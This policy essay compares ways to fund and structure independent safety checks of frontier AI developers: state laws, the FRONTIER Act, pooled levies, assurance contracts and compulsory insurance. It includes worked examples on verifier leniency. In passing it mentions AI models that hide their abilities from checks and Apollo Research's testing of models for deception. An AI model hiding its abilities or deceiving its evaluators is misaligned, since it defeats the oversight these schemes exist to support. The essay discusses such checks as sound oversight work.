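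Legislators removed most of the incentives for developers to take part. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill originally let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version dropped that presumption and created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and a tougher one for developers that wanted to show they had done more. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed the commission and both sets of standards. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

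A rough calculation shows how much weaker this incentive is. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit. A legal presumption that cut the chance to 5% would be worth $25 million to the developer, enough to pay for a very thorough check. If an audit that is only "relevant" cut the chance to 9%, it would be worth $5 million.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry that the state must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law, so the ban may not cover every test of what a model can do. Auditors pay an annual fee and can lose their registration for breaking the rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the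 audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer later may therefore have a reason to be lenient.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted several earlier California bills that would have required outside audits, and by July 2026 none of those requirements had become law. In a letter opposing AB 1405, industry groups called the existing supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and complained that no standards bound them. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules for who may audit and how. On that view, California has started with the rules that a mandate would depend on. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, similarly told CIO Dive that she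 expects more required audits to follow. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful models, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

Connecticut is trying out Fathom's model in a small pilot. Governor Ned Lamont signed the law, Senate Bill 5, on 27 May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an April analysis of the bill by the state legislature's research office, describes the pilot. From July 2027 to June 2030, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own definition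 of acceptable risk for the dangers it wants to check and ways to measure them. The department signs an agreement with each verifier it approves.

A Connecticut developer can use its verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for the kinds of harm the verifier checked. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. A developer also loses the right to use this evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. These limits make it harder for a developer to buy a certificate and then stop being careful, but they also make the certificate worth less. An evaluation of the pilot, due by the end of 2028, will consider how many companies took part, which should show whether this kind of evidence is enough to attract them. Virginia has so far only asked a state commission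 to study the idea, according to Fathom.

Illinois went further with SB 315. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it provides for an annual audit of whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, which is the developer's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. Like the audits in the White House accord, this one can't do much about a developer whose own rules are weak.

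### The FRONTIER Act and the European Code

The FRONTIER Act would address weak rules by requiring two checks. Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their frameworks and actual safeguards are adequate. This second check would cover models that developers use only internally, as well as those they release.

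Under the bill, an Under Secretary in the Commerce Department would license verifiers, and each developer would hire one. The verifier would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. The bill allows the developer to pay for the annual audit but bans any payment that depends on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Under Secretary would write most of the rules on licensed verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest.

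The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not quietly negotiate changes first. A bad report would not automatically stop a release, but the developer would have 14 days to explain what it plans to fix, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether the plan is adequate. The developer would also publish a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. The Under Secretary could write further rules on when a developer must make corrections.

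The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers would therefore have a good reason to record the problems they find.

But the bill defines an acceptable level of risk as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, so officials may find it hard to tell a lenient verifier from an optimistic one. Victims of a disaster could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so they would have little power to punish a careless one. The law professor Gabriel Weil would instead rely mainly on liability, backed by insurance.

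The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called for a committee vote on it in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

The European Union's closest thing to a mandate is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers choose whether to sign it, but one that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories whose models could cause harm on a very large scale agree to have qualified outside evaluators test them, in addition to their own tests. A developer may skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't appoint any. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer may lose little if its search fails, so the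 requirement's effect depends on how closely the European Commission examines the search.

### Shopping for leniency

Developers choose their verifiers under all of these arrangements, so they may look for a lenient one. Suppose a strict verifier passes 60% of models and a lenient one passes 95%. If failing costs a developer $200 million in delays and lost sales, its expected loss is $80 million with the strict verifier and $10 million with the lenient one, so choosing the lenient one saves it $70 million on average.

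The government can threaten to revoke a lenient verifier's licence. If the licence is worth $100 million and the verifier has a 20% chance of losing it, leniency costs the verifier $20 million on average. The threat works only if the verifier gains less than that by being lenient. But the developer could pay the verifier $30 million out of its own gain from leniency, and both would still profit.

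Bans on payments that depend on the result prevent an open reward of that kind, but a developer can still reward leniency with repeat business. Suppose the developer pays a normal fee of $10 million a year, half of which is profit for the verifier. A verifier that keeps the client for five years makes $25 million in profit, more than the $20 million it risks. The two sides don't have to discuss a deal, because the verifier knows that developers can switch to another verifier.

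A higher chance of discovery would discourage leniency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. If these repeat assessments raised the chance of losing the licence to 50%, leniency would cost the verifier $50 million on average, twice what it earns from keeping the client. Someone would have to pay for the repeat assessments, and a second verifier that also wants the developer's business may not want to embarrass the first.

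The government could also make failing a check less expensive. If failure led to $40 million of repairs instead of a $200 million loss, leniency would be worth only $14 million to the developer, less than the $20 million it would cost the verifier. A tough penalty gives developers more reason to look for a verifier that won't fail them. This favours the FRONTIER Act's approach, in which most bad reports lead to corrections and publicity, and only an imminent danger can lead to an emergency order.

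### Which payments make a verifier careful?

A verifier might also do poor work because good work costs more. Bova and colleagues examined this problem with a model in which the government pays the verifiers. Each verifier first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. AI companies see that choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. In the most important case, a company develops its systems safely if its verifier has invested and unsafely otherwise.

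In the main example, being a good verifier costs 1 unit more than being a poor one. A good verifier catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor one never does. The government pays 1.2 units, and the table shows what each kind of verifier earns under different rules for that payment.

| Rule for the payment of 1.2 | Good verifier (companies are safe) | Poor verifier (companies are unsafe) |
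|---|---|---|
| Every verifier gets it | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A verifier gets it for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Every verifier gets it, but loses it after missing an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

An unconditional payment fails because a low-quality verifier gets the same money without investing in good tools. Under the second rule, a bounty, the government pays a verifier only for catching unsafe companies. But a good verifier deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nobody to catch and earns nothing for its investment. Verifiers then stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 verifiers and 50 companies that imitated whichever of their peers did best. With bounties, no verifier invested in good tools in the long run.

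The third rule, which they call a vigilant incentive, rewards a verifier even when there is nothing to find. It works when the payment g satisfies

g > (r_L − r_H)/(1 − p_L²),

where r_L and r_H are the profits of a poor and a good verifier before the payment, and p_L is the chance that a poor one catches an unsafe company. In the example this comes to 1, so a payment of 1.2 is enough. If a poor verifier had a 50% chance of catching an unsafe company, the payment would have to exceed about 1.33, because a poor verifier would more often get away with its lack of investment.

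Even the vigilant incentive did not make every verifier invest. If companies are unsafe whatever the verifier does, a good verifier often misses something and loses its payment. With the numbers above, a good verifier would lose about 0.57 units on average, while a poor one would break even. A much larger payment would fix this, but it would lead to strict checking where the risk is too low to justify it.

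The model assumes that the government finds out whenever a verifier misses an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues say that the government needs a strong monitoring capacity of its own for this reason. Suppose it discovers only a fraction, d, of the misses. A good verifier still earns g − 1, but a poor one now keeps its payment with probability 1 − d and earns g(1 − d) on average. The good verifier does better only if

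g − 1 > g(1 − d), or g > 1/d.

If the government discovers 20% of misses, the payment has to be more than five times the extra cost of good work. The discovery rate could be much lower for risks that rarely turn into visible disasters.

The FRONTIER Act's licensing rule resembles the vigilant incentive, since a verifier keeps its business unless it misses a serious problem. But under the Act developers pay the verifiers, and the model doesn't let developers shop around, because it assigns each company a verifier. The model therefore supports penalties for missed dangers and gives a good reason to avoid bounties. It doesn't show that a market in which developers choose and pay their verifiers would work.

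### Scholl's objection and the defenders' reply

Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks that such a market would reward verifiers for being fast and cheap, and that any verifier demanding more than the government's minimum would lose clients. He compares verifiers to credit-rating agencies, which the government had also certified. Those agencies gave top ratings to bad packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank could take its business to a more agreeable agency.

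He also doubts that the government will punish verifiers hard enough. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and the same could happen with AI if only three or four verifiers can examine the most advanced models. If officials revoked a licence in only a quarter of the cases they discovered, the 20% chance in the earlier example would fall to 5%, and leniency would cost the verifier only $5 million on average.

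Customers may not put much pressure on developers either, since they bear only part of the harm. Scholl observes that the buyer of a building wants strict fire inspections, but some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly checked product with more features.

Defenders see the record of other industries differently. Fathom says it based its model on financial auditing and product safety certification, which it considers effective. Scholl reports that Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also says separate verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions, but Scholl replies that the facts about vaccines have had no such protection. Bova and colleagues offer the defenders some support. In their model, a regulatory market handles uncertainty better than direct government regulation, and it reduces risk with less unnecessary interference as long as it uses vigilant incentives.

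Both sides cite financial auditing, which is mandatory and widely used but has also failed badly. They disagree mainly about whether officials can spot and punish bad verifiers. The defenders' case is strongest for routine tests, because officials can cheaply repeat a sample of them. Scholl's is strongest for rare disasters, where years might pass before anyone learned that a verifier had been too generous. Delay weakens the threat of punishment, even if punishment eventually comes. At a discount rate of 8% a year, an expected loss of $20 million ten years from now is worth about $9 million today.

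One remedy is to assign verifiers to developers at random. Scholl warns that this would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. Officials might preserve competition by giving more assignments to verifiers whose earlier findings had held up, so that verifiers would compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing developers. However, this would require officials who can judge the work, and the lack of such officials is one of the main reasons for using private verifiers.

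### Would developers do only the minimum?

Some supporters of more checking worry about making it compulsory. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the least they can when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, worries more about voluntary tests that companies put on for show, and believes strong legal requirements can prevent them. She has also heard from evaluators who are careful about what they say because they want companies to let them back in.

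A mandate could increase the total amount of checking but lower the quality of the best checks. Suppose two of ten developers voluntarily spend $3 million each on outside checks, and the other eight spend nothing. A law then requires every developer to buy a check that costs $1 million. If the two careful developers cut back to the legal minimum, total spending rises from $6 million to $10 million, but nobody buys a $3 million check any more. If a $1 million check catches ordinary faults and only a $3 million one can find a model that hides its abilities, the law would extend checks for ordinary faults to eight more developers, but no developer's check could find such a model.

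The two developers are more likely to keep spending $3 million if customers can tell their reports from those that meet only the minimum. California's tougher set of standards would have helped by giving developers an official way to show that they had done more than the law required. The legislature removed it in August along with the commission.

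## The case for a levy or pooled fund

Under the American laws and bills so far, a developer chooses and pays its own verifier, so it can reward a lenient one with more work. Supporters of a pooled fund want developers, perhaps joined by governments and donors, to pay into a fund that none of them controls. The fund would then choose and pay the verifiers. If the law requires developers to contribute, the charge is a levy.

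### Proposals for a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose an "AI Assessment Fund". The top AI companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Large American listed companies pay their financial auditors similar sums. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money, and philanthropists could add to it. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and select and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period, and they could report interference through a protected channel.

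Koivula and Tlaie cite as a warning the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions from it in consulting fees. The example also shows a weakness in pooling, because a fund that took over the audit fees would have left more than half of Andersen's income from Enron in place. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

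Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators. She told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes bond-rating agencies made before the 2008 crisis. She also wants evaluators to share their results so they can judge the quality of each other's work.

Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has also raised the idea of pooled industry funding. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that he suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" as well. If each developer paid its own bill and an official chose the verifier, developers could no longer choose a verifier for its leniency. But the rule alone would raise no money for shared tools or for research that no single developer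 wants.

Anthropic supports pooling in principle. Its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments published in June (Anthropic, 2026), lists "pooled funding through a common industry fund" among the extra safeguards that a law could include. In September, Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", although Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent.

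A month later, Anthropic was pitching a draft bill to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report that the bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That doesn't rule out a pool, but developers could keep paying their evaluators directly. Anthropic evidently sees pooling as a goal but is willing to accept a law without it.

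Anthropic's deal with Accenture also shares a weakness with Enron's deal with Andersen, because the verifier has other business with the company it checks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the leading AI companies. A pooled fund would need a similar rule, because changing who pays for the check doesn't remove a verifier's other dealings with the developer.

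### Who pays, and on what base

Suppose five developers have annual revenues of $60 billion, $50 billion, $30 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $150 million a year, with the largest developer paying $60 million and the smallest $2 million. For comparison, Anthropic and Accenture are each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, though the money is for building capacity and may not all go on checks.

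Legislators could raise the same $150 million in other ways, such as charging developers by computing power or by the number of models they release. For example, the largest developer might account for 35% of the group's computing power and 6 of its 20 model releases, while the smallest accounts for 5% of the computing power and 2 releases.

| Base of the levy | Largest developer pays | Smallest developer pays | Smallest developer's payment as a share of its revenue |
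|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60 million | $2 million | 0.1% |
| Computing power | $52.5 million | $7.5 million | 0.375% |
| Number of models | $45 million | $15 million | 0.75% |
| Equal charge for each developer | $30 million | $30 million | 1.5% |

A levy on revenue would be the easiest for small developers to bear, but revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a company with few customers can still build a dangerous model. Revenue from AI is also hard to measure when a company adds AI to an existing search engine or office program. The computing power used to train a model is probably a better guide to what it can do, although Anthropic warns that training a dangerous model may take less of it over time. A charge per model would give developers a reason to present new models as updates to old ones.

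Koivula and Tlaie's choice of capital spending has a different problem. At their rate, a developer that spends $10 billion on its own data centres would pay $5 million, but one that spends the same amount renting computers from a cloud company might pay nothing, because rent isn't normally capital spending. The fund would need to count rent too, or collect from the cloud company.

Legislators could also exempt small developers. Anthropic would apply its proposed rules only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. For a levy, it may be simpler to exempt part of every developer's revenue, so that none faces a sudden bill for crossing a threshold. If the first $5 billion were exempt, the rate would have to rise to about 0.117% to raise the same $150 million.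 The smallest developer would pay nothing, the $8 billion developer would pay $3.5 million instead of $8 million, and the largest would pay about $64.5 million.

### Who sets the budget

With a fixed rate, the budget depends on the industry's sales. If the five developers' revenue doubled, the fund would get $300 million, even with the same number of models to check. In a slump, it might have to dismiss staff just as developers were cutting their own safety teams. The alternative is to set the budget first and then divide it among the developers.

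If contributors vote on the budget, how they split the cost affects how much they want to spend. In the five-party example of the contribution model, the best total was $25 million. If each party pays in proportion to what checking is worth to it, all five want exactly that amount, because a party that gets 8% of the benefit also pays 8% of the cost. If they split the cost equally, their preferred budgets are $50 million, $30 million, $20 million, $15 million and $10 million, and a majority vote results in a budget of $20 million.

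Neither vote accounts for harm to people outside the group, so there is good reason to let a public body set the budget, or at least a minimum, after hearing from the contributors.

### Who picks the verifier and the questions

Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The lenient verifier in the earlier example would still risk losing $20 million, but pleasing the developer would no longer win it repeat business. Researchers have tried a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

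Someone also has to decide what the verifier examines. The outside investigators of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face agreed their scope with OpenAI, and MINT Research reports that this scope excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine training as well as finished models. It argues that developers have the least reason to look at the cases where an outsider is most needed. A fund could commission outside examinations of training even if no developer asked for them.

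Developers may not want to show their secrets to a verifier they didn't choose. In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google tried a way to limit what each side had to reveal. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on protected hardware that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's inner workings from AVERI. The protection is thought to add less than 5% to the computing required, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and reviewing code. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it relied on Google's own services to verify the hardware.

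### What a refusal costs

A developer might refuse to pay, or pay and then refuse the verifier access. A flat fine of $10 million would deter the smallest developer in the example from withholding its $2 million levy, but the largest would save $50 million by paying the fine instead of its $60 million levy. A fine of 0.3% of revenue would cost every developer three times its levy. Anthropic similarly proposes penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, though its proposal concerns failures such as skipping a required evaluation.

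A developer could gain much more by refusing access than it pays in levies if the verifier was likely to find something that would delay a release. Anthropic suggests, as one option for governments, barring a developer from releasing further models until it corrects a violation, which could include giving an evaluator too little time or access. A voluntary fund could do little more than announce that a developer had refused.

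### Why a voluntary fund would probably fall short

Suppose the five developers agree to give 0.1% of their revenue to the fund each year, but any of them can leave. If the developer with $30 billion in revenue leaves, it saves $30 million a year and the fund shrinks by a fifth, to $120 million. As in the contribution model, it has a financial reason to stay only if the checking its $30 million would fund is worth at least that much to it alone. That is unlikely when most of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public.

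The AI industry already has a voluntary pool. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund, initially promising a little over $10 million in total. The example levy would raise about that much every month. The AI Safety Fund gives grants for research, including better ways to test models, and doesn't exist to check its members' safety claims. Its size is therefore only weak evidence of how much developers would give to a fund for checking those claims.

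Voluntary pools have worked in other industries. Koivula and Tlaie describe one that began after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV, one of Germany's well-known inspection organisations. But each member got its own boiler inspected and insured, and the association could deny both to anyone who hadn't joined. An AI fund could also limit its checks to members' models, but the developers whose models most needed checking might be the most likely to stay out.

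### Pledges that come back if the target is missed

Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in 1989 that a group can sometimes overcome free riding without forcing anyone to pay. An organiser sets a funding target and asks for pledges. If the total falls short, everyone gets their money back and the project does not go ahead.

Suppose a shared testing laboratory would cost $100 million and be worth $40 million to each of five firms. The organiser asks each firm for $20 million. If four have pledged, the fifth can pay $20 million for a laboratory worth $40 million to it, a gain of $20 million. If it refuses, the laboratory isn't built and it gains nothing. No firm can free ride, because the laboratory needs all five contributions.

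The five firms could still fail to build the laboratory. If a firm expects the other four to pledge nothing, its $20 million would achieve nothing, so it has no particular reason to pledge. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out with a technical assumption, roughly that players allow for a small chance that the others will behave unexpectedly. They also assume that everyone knows what the laboratory is worth to everyone else, but real firms would have reason to understate its value to them.

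A refund also doesn't guarantee a fair split. If two firms convince the others that they will never pay, the remaining three might pledge $35 million, $35 million and $30 million. Each of the three still comes out ahead, so none would withdraw, and the other two get the laboratory for free.

Firms must also believe the organiser's threat to cancel. Suppose the organiser would go ahead with $80 million and build a laboratory worth 80% as much. A firm that withholds its pledge then gains $32 million, compared with $20 million if it pays. This is a serious problem for AI checks, because most testing programmes can be made a little smaller. Pledges suit a single large project, such as a secure testing facility, better than a yearly budget.

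In 1998 Alexander Tabarrok proposed a "dominant assurance contract", which adds a bonus to the refund. Suppose the project goes ahead only if all five firms sign. If any refuse, the organiser charges the firms that signed nothing and pays each of them $1 million.

| What the other four firms do | What a firm gains by signing | What it gains by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All four sign | $20 million | Nothing |
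| At least one refuses | $1 million | Nothing |

Each firm does better by signing whatever the others do, so it doesn't have to guess their decisions. If all five reason this way, they build the laboratory and the organiser never pays a bonus. The most the organiser could owe is $4 million, if four sign and one refuses. A foundation could therefore risk $4 million to bring about $100 million of spending by developers. Because it would pay only if the project failed, developers couldn't use its money as a reason to contribute less.

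The contract is weaker if the organiser needs only some of the signatures. Suppose four firms are enough and each signer pays $25 million. If four have signed, the fifth gains $40 million by refusing and only $15 million by signing, so each firm would prefer that the other four sign. But requiring all five gives each a veto. A firm that values the laboratory at only $15 million would lose $5 million if it signed and the project went ahead, because it would pay $20 million. If the others expect it to refuse, they can sign just to collect the bonus, and the organiser loses $4 million. The organiser therefore needs a good estimate of what the project is worth to each firm before making the offer.

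Neither arrangement can raise more than checking is worth to the firms. If the laboratory were worth $15 million to each of the five firms and $100 million to the public, the firms would give at most $75 million towards its $100 million cost. A levy or a government contribution could raise the remaining $25 million.

### Fees in other industries

American regulators have collected compulsory fees for decades. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB proposes a yearly budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve, and raises most of the money by charging listed companies in proportion to their market value. The smallest companies pay nothing. The PCAOB's budget for 2025 was about $400 million.

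The fee has given the PCAOB a steady income but hasn't protected it from politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC. The board survived because the Senate's rules adviser found that the proposal didn't belong in a budget bill.

The PCAOB is a good precedent for collecting a levy but a poor one for assigning verifiers, because listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The levy funds only the PCAOB's oversight of those auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Funding such a body would cost much less than paying for every check, but developers could still reward a lenient verifier.

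Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs since 1992. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and a small company could ask for a waiver for its first application. Fees cover about two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. A company can't pick its reviewers, who are government employees.

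The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. They pay roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus around $320 an hour for the commission's work on their own applications. Charging both kinds of fee would also suit AI, because a yearly levy can pay for shared tools and investigations, while an hourly charge discourages a developer from submitting many slightly different models at everyone else's expense.

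Congress came close to taking the choice of credit rating agency away from the issuers who pay for ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Al Franken and Roger Wicker under which a board would choose the agency that gave a new package of loans its first rating, and the issuer would still pay. But the final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. In December 2012 SEC staff recommended a public discussion in their report. The SEC held one in 2013 but never adopted the system.

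Critics of the proposal doubted that a board could tell which agencies were accurate, and feared that investors would trust a rating too much if the government had picked the rater. Both problems could arise in AI, where a verifier's mistakes may go unnoticed for years. Nobody tried the system, so its fate is better evidence of how hard such a law is to pass than of how well it would work.

### Could the industry capture the fund?

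A fund can keep a verifier from depending on a single developer, but developers may still share interests. A verifier that passed every model would please all five contributors. In a voluntary fund, the largest developer in the example could also threaten to withdraw its 40% of the budget. A levy removes that threat, although the developer can still lobby the legislators who set the rate.

Drug fees show how this influence can work. Congress must renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and deadlines might cause hurried decisions no matter who pays. Still, an AI fund should probably not let contributors bargain over how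 long a check takes.

Koivula and Tlaie would give industry and civil society a say in running the fund and ask both for advice on who qualifies as an assessor. Contributors know a lot about testing, so their advice is useful, but they shouldn't have a majority on the board or be able to reject a verifier without giving a reason. Public money, as in Siegel-Singh's proposal, would also make the fund less dependent on developers' goodwill.

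Brundage and colleagues think the evidence is too limited to recommend any payment model, but that even a small levy could pay for much more auditing. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest employers of these evaluators, receives £66 million a year, so the example levy could fund more than one institute of that size.

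### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

New rules often favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear the American government's safety framework will entrench large companies with "government-approved" models. Anthropic accepts part of this concern, and its *Third-party testing* calls for tests light enough not to disadvantage small companies.

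A levy on revenue would cost small developers less than a law requiring each developer to buy its own check. If a thorough check costs $20 million, the developer with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue under such a law. Under the levy, it would pay $2 million for the same check. The fund could pay for checks of all five developers with $100 million and have $50 million left for shared work. The largest developer has more reason to object, because it would pay $60 million and get one $20 million check.

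A government can tax a foreign developer's sales within its borders, but it may struggle to collect if the company has no office or assets there. Not paying would give the company only a small price advantage, because a 0.1% levy on a $20 monthly subscription is 2 cents. The fund's loss of access to the company is likely to matter more, since a developer that can ignore the levy can also turn away the fund's verifiers.

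Open-weight developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. They may earn little from the model even if millions of people use it, so a levy on revenue might raise almost nothing from them. But a verifier can test the model without their permission. The fund could pay for this with other developers' money, which seems unfair to them but protects the public. The verifier would have to wait for the release, though, and the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

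### Antitrust

Competition law limits what rivals may agree to do. Developers that jointly decided how much to spend on checks, or refused to deal with a demanding verifier, could face lawsuits from customers or the verifier. They might also use meetings about the fund to share release dates or agree to slow down. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent nonprofit would help with these concerns, and point out that the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, originally ran the AI Safety Fund.

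A levy set by law carries less antitrust risk than a voluntary fund, because developers would be obeying a statute instead of making an agreement with one another. Each could report its revenue to a public body without discussing it with rivals. A voluntary fund could start sooner, but its members might want the government's assurance that it won't prosecute them, and that assurance wouldn't necessarily stop private lawsuits.

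## The case for making insurers pay

The managers of a pooled fund could choose a strict verifier, but they would lose no money if it missed something dangerous, whereas an insurer could lose a great deal paying for the damage. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, therefore proposes that the law require leading AI developers to carry liability insurance. Their insurers would do the checking that other plans give to licensed verifiers.

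### How compulsory insurance would work

Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay claims. Each developer would buy a yearly policy for its whole business and would remain legally responsible for any harm it caused. Before setting the premium, the insurer would assess the developer's models, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator. It could refuse further cover unless the developer fixed a fault. It would reassess the risk if the developer began a major training run, published a model's weights or built a model with abilities beyond those already assessed.

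The developer would still bear much of the cost, because the insurer would include it in the premium. But the insurer would choose the evaluator and would have a reason to want accurate answers. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, all covered by its policy. The insurer will pay an average of $20 million a year. If a $5 million check leads to repairs that halve the chance, the insurer saves an average of $10 million a year, so the check is worth buying.

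Developers could still look for a lenient insurer, but one that assumed the chance was 1% and charged $10 million would lose $10 million a year on average. However, there is about an 82% chance of ten years without an accident, so the insurer could look profitable for a decade. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions a suspicion that some insurance staff underprice slow-developing risks and leave the claims to their successors.

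Weil expects insurers to charge more when they can't tell how dangerous a developer's systems are. A developer could then lower its premium by giving evaluators better access. Like Scholl, he doubts that customers would put enough pressure on developers, since much of the harm would fall on other people. He argues that manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories for serious tests because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt.

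The plan to make insurers pay for safety checks depends on courts making developers pay for the harm their AI causes. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage that nobody can make it pay for.

### How insurers shared the cost of testing

Insurers can free ride on one another too. If one pays to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium without paying for the improvement. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $30 million a year and reduces claims by $100 million, spread equally over five insurers. Each saves $20 million, so none would pay for the laboratory alone. If they split the cost equally, each pays $6 million and has a net gain of $14 million.

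Fire insurers did something like this in 1894, when they backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Weil stresses that the laboratory earned its reputation while it answered to insurers, who paid when it was wrong. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association's model safety codes gain legal force only when governments adopt them, which governments usually do.

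Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, but the institute wasn't founded until 1959, so compulsory insurance may not lead to shared testing quickly. In the laboratory example, each insurer could also save its $6 million by leaving and using the published results. These cases are good evidence that insurers can overcome free riding, but they don't show that insurers always will.

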